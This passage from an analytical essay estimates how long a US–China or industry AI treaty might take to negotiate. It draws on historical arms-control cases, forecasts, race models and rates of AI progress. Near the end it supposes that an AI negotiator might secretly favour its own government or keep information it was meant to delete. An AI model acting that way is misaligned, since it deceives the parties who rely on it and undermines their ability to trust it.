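The 9.4-year figure accounts for more than 40% of the average, and it measures a different interval from the others. A country that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already agreed to accept inspectors, so the figure includes none of the bargaining over whether to have a treaty. It also runs to entry into force instead of signature. Without it, the other four groups average

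(0.34 + 0.78 + 0.58 + 0.96)/0.8 ≈ 3.3 years.

If Guest had then subtracted the same half-year, his forecast would have been a little under three years. The 9.4 years are still a useful warning that countries can be slow to agree on the terms of inspection, even after accepting inspection in principle.

The remaining evidence is more limited than four groups would suggest, because the fourth is a subset of the third, which comes from Simonelli's data. Guest acknowledged that the groups overlapped and that his data missed progress made before formal talks.

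The four years apply only if the two countries negotiate seriously and would succeed given enough time. Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40%, assuming that both countries had a risk awareness moment and that people worried about AI pushed hard for a treaty. He multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to ask for by a 70% chance that they and China would then begin serious negotiations. He found no good data on how often proposed agreements reach serious negotiations, so both numbers are his judgement.

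Guest imagined a roughly lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow outcomes. If the median is four years, the chance of signature is about 25% within three years and 70% within five. Multiplying by the 40% chance of serious talks lowers those figures to about 10% and 28%. They would be lower still if some serious talks failed. At Konken's failure rate of 46%, the chance of ever getting a treaty would be 0.4 × 0.54, or about 22%.

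Guest expected little delay after signature, giving a 70% chance that within six months the treaty would be fully in force or countries would mostly be following it informally. That would be fast by past standards. KEI, an organisation that works on intellectual property, has listed 21 agreements, mostly on other subjects, and half took at least about 1.9 years to enter into force. The list is not a random sample, and many of the agreements needed ratification by 20 or more countries, so two frightened governments could probably move faster.

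### The pandemic agreement

Guest's main reason for expecting haste was fear, but a recent disaster doesn't always produce a quick agreement. In March 2021, while Covid-19 was still killing thousands of people a day, more than 20 national leaders called for a pandemic treaty. That December, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate one. They missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted the text in May 2025, 50 months after the leaders' call.

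Even then, they had not settled how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. They left this question, one of the hardest, to an annex that countries had to settle before they could sign the agreement. The United States had withdrawn from the talks in January 2025, after a change of president.

Governments agreed that Covid had been a disaster but wanted different things from a treaty. Some cared most about vaccines for poor countries, others about supply chains, animal health or stronger health systems. The final text included something on most of these subjects but left each country in control of its own health policy. Governments reached agreement by asking little of one another, and it still took more than four years.

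The WHO has more than 190 members, so its talks on the pandemic agreement are a poor guide to how long two countries would need. A ban on training runs above a certain size would also have a clearer purpose than that agreement. But the United States and China could easily make their talks as unwieldy by adding military AI, chip exports and open-weight models. Fear may also fade before negotiators finish. The WHO declared the Covid emergency over in May 2023, two years before its members adopted the agreement.

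The Cuban missile crisis led to agreements within a year partly because negotiators had been arguing over nuclear tests since 1955 and already had a limited ban to fall back on. After the pandemic struck, negotiators still had to work out what they wanted from an agreement. If a frightening AI incident came before anyone had settled the main terms of a treaty, the talks could take as long as the pandemic talks did.

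### The forecasts and events to December 2026

A follow-up report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre examined whether a treaty like Guest's could come in time to be useful. Its author first guessed that negotiations would take one to two years after a risk awareness moment, since alarmed governments might agree in principle and leave the details until later. That guess came from intuition, without any comparison with past agreements. The author then adopted Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had done more research.

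The report estimated a 44% chance that American policy elites were already having a risk awareness moment in 2023, and put the chance for China at a little over half. It gave a 60% chance of one by 2026. It also estimated at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time to put a treaty in place before it became pointless, for example because AI systems no longer needed many chips. This last estimate covers only whether there would be enough time, not whether governments would agree to a treaty.

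How the forecasts compare with events depends on when the risk awareness moment came, if it has come at all.

| Possible starting point | Signature after one to two years | Signature after four years (two to eight) | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023: Bletchley Declaration | November 2024 to November 2025 | November 2027 (2025 to 2031) | 37 months later, no talks on limits |
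| July 2026: attack on Hugging Face | July 2027 to July 2028 | July 2030 (2028 to 2034) | Less than five months later, no talks on limits |

If the Bletchley Declaration was the starting point, the shorter guess has already proved wrong. Guest's has not, since his distribution gives only about a one-in-four chance of signature within 37 months, even when talks are serious. But Bletchley was probably not a risk awareness moment among policymakers, because governments there discussed research and further summits, and nobody was close to considering a ban on training runs.

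July 2026 is a better candidate, at least for the AI companies, because by September many of their employees and several of their chief executives had backed some form of pacing. The American government had not, and President Donald Trump still opposed global regulation in November.

Guest thought concern in one country might be enough, because its government could offer the other something in return for joining. China is asking for cooperation, but the United States is ahead and controls the best chips, so it has more to give up and more to offer. China also seems to have little to offer a president who wants to win the race. Guest's four years have not started if policymakers in Washington have not yet had their risk awareness moment.

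## What sped and slowed the cases, and how AI differs

The five historical cases took between one and thirteen years to get from a trigger to working checks. Formal talks account for little of that range, since they lasted less than a year in every case except SALT. The wait before talks opened varied much more, from one month to eleven years.

| Case | Trigger | Talks open | Signature or founding | First working checks | Months between the dates | Level reached |
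|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | December 1920 | November 1921 | February 1922 | February 1924 | 11 + 3 + 24 = 38 | Binding, no common body |
| SALT I | January 1967 | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 34 + 30 + 5 = 69 | Binding, with a joint commission but no inspectors |
| Coal and steel community | May 1950 | June 1950 | April 1951 | August 1952 | 1 + 10 + 16 = 27 | Binding rules under a common body |
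| Argentina and Brazil | October 1979 | November 1990 | July 1991 | By the end of 1992 | 133 + 8 + 17 = 158 at most | Binding rules under a common body |
| American nuclear operators | March 1979 | April-May 1979 | December 1979 | By March 1980 | 1 + 8 + 3 = 12 at most | Commitments checked by outsiders |
| Frontier AI companies | July 2026 | Around August 2026 | September 2026 | None yet under the Accord | About 2.5 to signature | Voluntary joint commitments |
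| United States and China on AI | November 2023 | May 2024 | November 2024 (nuclear statement) | None | 6 + 6 = 12 to signature | Voluntary joint commitments |

The superpowers had been arguing about nuclear weapons since 1946, so SALT I is the last part of a longer process. The row for the United States and China covers only their promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The two countries have not opened talks on limiting AI training.

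Five completed cases are too few to isolate a cause, and all five ended in agreement. The failures described alongside them help test any explanation of the successes, because it may fit the failures just as well.

### Testing the explanations

Shared shocks seem to have sped cooperation more than anything else, but not reliably. INPO followed Three Mile Island by nine months, the hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis by eight, and the AI companies signed their Accord 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. But Hiroshima led to no agreement, American chemical companies took nearly five years to respond to Bhopal, and the pandemic agreement took more than four. The quick agreements required the parties to give up very little. The best example of real restraint soon after a shock is the 1963 test ban, but negotiators had already been working on it for eight years.

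Economic models differ on whether greater danger alone would lead to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that it can, but in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, rivals race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

Larger groups tended to reach agreement faster in these cases, the opposite of what trade statistics suggest. The two slowest cases, SALT and the Argentine-Brazilian talks, involved two countries each, while six countries set up the coal and steel community in 27 months and 54 companies had paid to join INPO within a year. The small number of parties probably didn't cause the delay, since both slow cases dealt with each pair of rivals' most sensitive technology, while the larger groups were asking for less or had a stronger power behind them. Adding Google, Meta and xAI to a deal between OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be easier than getting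 a deal between the US and China.

Ease of checking fits the record better. Rivals limited battleships and missile silos, which they could count from outside, but in 1946 they failed to limit atomic plants, which they could not count that way. However, the 1927 Geneva conference failed to limit cruisers, which were as visible as battleships. Argentina and Brazil reached an agreement on enrichment plants, which are fairly easy to hide, after showing each other their own. Distrustful rivals probably need to be able to check compliance before they will sign an agreement, but being able to check doesn't make them want to sign. Inspectors can count AI chips, as rivals counted battleships, but they cannot yet see what the chips are doing.

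The cost of the race pushed Britain and Japan towards naval limits, and a shortage of money helped move Argentina and Brazil towards cooperation. The cost of racing played no part in INPO, whose members were not racing. In 1955 John Foster Dulles treated the cost as a reason to wait, since he expected the Soviet Union to tire first. Unlike battleships, new AI models bring in revenue, so the race can look like a good investment for as long as shareholders are willing to fund it.

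A first concession by the stronger side worked quickly in 1921, when Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap more American tonnage than he asked of any other country. It worked more slowly in South America, where Argentina was ahead in uranium enrichment when it proposed mutual inspections in 1985, and Brazil would not discuss inspectors until after it had caught up. China might likewise put off an American offer today until it had caught up. The side that is behind can also make the first concession. The Soviet Union did so in 1958 by halting its nuclear tests, which led to a moratorium within eight months.

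An outside sponsor helped France and West Germany, but the same sponsor also pressed for the European Defence Community, which failed. The Washington treaty and SALT had no sponsor. American export restrictions on Argentina and Brazil at first led both countries to speed up their enrichment work. The White House is a possible sponsor for the American AI companies and brought six of them together 17 days after Dario Amodei's essay, but the United States and China have no such sponsor.

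Of the factors that sped agreement, starting with a narrow subject has the fewest exceptions. Negotiators succeeded with battleships, atmospheric tests, missile launchers, coal and steel, and a dispute over a dam. They failed or took years when they tried to settle all atomic energy, general disarmament or every aspect of pandemics at once. The main counterexample is the European Defence Community, which failed although it dealt only with armies. But rivals then compete over whatever a narrow agreement leaves out, as states did with cruisers and warheads and as AI developers could with better algorithms.

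### Kupchan's route from enemies to friends

Arms limits don't require rivals to like each other, as SALT showed. Charles Kupchan, a political scientist at Georgetown University, studied the more ambitious change in which they stop being rivals. He examined 20 cases, from the Swiss cantons of 1291 to the present, and counted a case as a success only if war between the countries had become unthinkable. In a talk published as the Carnegie Council's *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), he illustrated his four stages with Britain and the United States:

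1. Unilateral accommodation. A country with too many enemies makes a concession to one of them. In 1895 the United States demanded a say in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. Britain refused until its admirals said they did not have the ships for a war, then accepted arbitration.
2. Reciprocal restraint. For two or three years the rivals test each other with small exchanges. Britain and the United States dealt with fishing in the Bering Sea before they settled the Alaskan border and the right to build a canal in Panama.
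3. Social integration. Contacts spread from diplomats to traders, financiers, tourists and writers.
4. New shared narratives. By 1903 Americans were calling the British cousins, and President Theodore Roosevelt thought that a war between them would be a civil war.

Leaders often begin reconciling in private, because opponents at home can easily attack them for being kind to an old enemy. Half of Kupchan's cases failed, usually because a domestic group that stood to lose from reconciliation blocked it. The countries that succeeded often put their hardest disputes aside until they trusted each other more. If the Iroquois council couldn't resolve a tribe's grievance, the tribe might stay away for a year or two, until the dispute had cooled.

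Kupchan also found that diplomacy comes before economic ties. In many of his cases, trade between the rivals fell while their relations improved, and he concluded that investment follows a political settlement rather than producing one. The coal and steel community fits this claim less well, because the settlement was itself about an industry. Still, Robert Schuman made his offer almost three years before the common market opened. If Kupchan is right, Chinese purchases of American chips won't lead to limits on AI unless the two governments also negotiate them.

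Three scholars reviewed Kupchan's book in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4* (Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues, 2012). Seva Gunitsky's most damaging objection is that Kupchan compares reconciliations that lasted with those that collapsed but leaves out concessions that a rival ignored or answered with an attack, so readers can't tell from the book how often a concession works. Gunitsky also says that none of the three successful groups of allied states began with a unilateral concession. He and Greg Anderson argue that European integration depended on American money and protection, which Kupchan barely discusses.

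Stacie Goddard objects that Kupchan's starting condition, "strategic necessity", is so broad that it could cover almost any reason for making peace. She thinks Britain's military weakness explains its reconciliation with the United States, and that talk of a common Anglo-Saxon identity merely helped sell the policy at home.

Kupchan accepted that his theory is complex and that he could have said more about domestic politics. He replied to Gunitsky that the criticism covered only three of the 20 cases. That reply is weak because those three are his only successful security communities, the category closest to lasting cooperation under common rules. His stages help describe how some reconciliations went, but they are poor evidence that a concession will start one.

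Kupchan's theory is discouraging about the United States and China even if it is right. He considers similar social orders and some common culture necessary for lasting peace, but not democracy. He does not think reconciliation between the United States and China is futile, but he expects it to be harder and to go less far than it did between Britain and the United States. At an event summarised in the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, Martha Finnemore asked how countries could begin if one of the conditions were missing, and the summary records no answer. The timescale is also a problem, since the British and American reconciliation took 11 years, from 1895 to 1906, and the Argentine and Brazilian one took 19 by Kupchan's dating, from 1979 to 1998.

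AI companies could follow the first half of this path. Anthropic made a unilateral concession when it promised to admit evaluators, and OpenAI responded with a weaker promise within about two months. They have also put off the hardest question, how fast each may develop new models. The later stages suit countries better than companies. Engineers at rival companies signed a common letter in July, a small sign of the third stage, but antitrust law exists to stop competitors from cooperating too closely. A company's attitude can also change with its chief executive or its share price. Companies that sustained reciprocal restraint for two years would probably do better to ask for a law than to wait for a shared identity.

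### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

Reciprocal restraint requires rivals to learn about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race in which such knowledge often makes the race more dangerous, contrary to the usual argument that transparency makes rivals safer.

In this model of an AI race, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is small,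 cutting safety affects who wins more than capability does.

Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

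When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. It still gains as much from moving ahead.

Now suppose every capability is public and the best team leads the next by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It gains from doing so if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, its payoff when the leader wins. The leader therefore keeps its safety down to

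s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1.

If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of working safely. The leader takes more risk when its lead is smaller.

With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
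| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, with μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams cut safety here, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when both μ and enmity are low.

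The model assumes that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. In their version, a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and more than 99% if m is 10. They find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger that others will discover they are close. Ignorance can certainly drive a race. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

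Neither model includes an agreement that anyone could break. Both are also one-shot races that leave out time, so they can't account for the strongest argument for transparency, which is that it lets a firm detect whether its rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk from further development outweighs the profit. For example, a firm may continue if another month of work raises profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of disaster. Once the gain falls to 2%, the firm stops, because it knows that its rival will see this and have the same reason to stop.

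Both arguments can be right because they concern different facts. An inspector can report that a company has kept to a limit without revealing how good its best model is. Details about progress can be dangerous to share: METR's finding that AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace of improvement, for example, could persuade a competitor a few months behind to cut its safety work. But rivals may also need some of this information, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build. For companies only months apart, it seems best to share evidence of compliance first and detailed measures of progress only once a limit is in place.

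### A technology that changes during the talks

One new weapon, the missile with multiple warheads, undermined part of SALT. Diplomats negotiating over AI could face several changes of that size before they finish.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) collected estimates of the pace of AI progress in early 2025. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms were making that computing power about three times as effective each year. Together, these multiplied effective training compute by about 13.5 a year (4.5 × 3). Improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, added roughly another factor of three, according to an informal estimate by Anthropic. If those rates continued, the technology would grow by these factors during talks as long as the earlier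 ones.

| Length of talks | Effective training compute | Including later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Washington) | 1.9 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 months (coal and steel) | 9 times | 22 times |
| 30 months (SALT I) | 670 times | 10,000 times |
| 4 years (Oliver Guest's forecast) | 33,000 times | 2.7 million times |

The last row describes a change close to one that has already happened. OpenAI's GPT-2 was barely coherent in 2019. GPT-4, about four years later, used 100,000 to one million times as much effective training compute, or closer to ten million times with later improvements. If a treaty took four years to negotiate, the talks might begin with AI systems like GPT-2 and end with systems approaching GPT-4.

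These figures are rough. Epoch AI's 90% range for annual growth in training compute between 2022 and 2024 was 1.5 to 11.8 times. With the same rate of algorithmic progress, this would multiply effective compute by about 400 to 1.6 million over four years. The pace may also have risen since early 2025. If METR's finding about Anthropic held for all frontier developers, AI would now progress about as much during two years of talks as it previously did in four years.

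Spending years negotiating a fixed number is therefore a bad idea. The Washington treaty could cap battleships at 35,000 tons and keep that limit for more than a decade. An AI agreement would be more likely to last if it settled how inspectors check the limit and let a standing body set it, as the coal and steel treaty let the High Authority set prices and quotas. But governments would have to give that body its power in advance, and the United States and China would find this harder than agreeing on one number.

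Rapid progress also changes what each side wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree now that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to offer that deal.

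The shrinking room for a deal is easy to illustrate. Suppose a country values a share x of future power at √x, and has a probability p of winning everything in a race. It will accept any guaranteed share of at least p², and its rival will accept at least (1 − p)². What is left to bargain over is

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p).

This is half of everything when the two are evenly matched, 18% when one has a 90% chance of winning, and 2% when one has a 99% chance. The square root is an arbitrary way to represent caution, but any cautious pair would have less to gain from a deal as the winner became clearer. Consistent with this, the Soviet Union and Brazil accepted limits once they had roughly caught up. The calculation assumes that the winner would keep its promise, and nobody has shown how a country without superintelligence could enforce a promise made by a country that had it.

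The speed of AI progress has one advantage for negotiators. If AI causes more accidents as it improves, governments will have more occasions to act, and a proposal that fails after one incident may succeed after the next.

### Whether AI could shorten the talks

AI might also speed up diplomacy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt it would do so enough. They argue that new treaties and institutions could take years even with superintelligent help. People can't think or build trust much faster than they do now, and institutions follow their own schedules. American regulators met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' notice of such a meeting.

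Haste can also make decisions worse. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within a day, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

The same paper also gives reasons why AI could make agreement easier. AI diplomats could explore far more possible bargains than human delegations have time for, and AI brokers could spot trades that nobody had thought to propose. Two AI delegates could learn their governments' secrets, work out a deal, and then forget everything except its terms. This could show whether the two sides' minimum terms were compatible without revealing those terms, which would remove one of the main reasons for holding out.

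After an agreement is signed, AI could watch for breaches without exposing private data, and "treaty bots" might enforce the terms automatically. But such an agreement could continue indefinitely even if both parties came to regret it.

The dates of the five historical cases suggest how much time AI could save by speeding up formal talks. Those talks took 59 of the 304 months, or about a fifth, so four fifths of the time would have remained even if AI had reduced them to nothing. That time went to waiting for governments to want a deal, ratifying it and setting up the checks. Argentina and Brazil account for much of the waiting, but without them the talks still took only about a third of the total.

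AI could probably save more time by helping engineers build the equipment for checking what chips are doing. If AI systems helped them finish it in one year instead of five, that would remove a longer delay than any drafting tool could. Each government would still want its own experts to test the equipment, which would be slow.

The two governments would also have to trust the AI negotiator. China would suspect an American model of favouring the United States or of keeping information it was supposed to delete, and Americans would suspect a Chinese model of the same. Checking such a system could be as hard as checking a data centre, and a system able to settle the central bargain might well be one of those the treaty was meant to prevent. Simple drafting and translation tools avoid the problem of trust, since each side can use its own and read the result.
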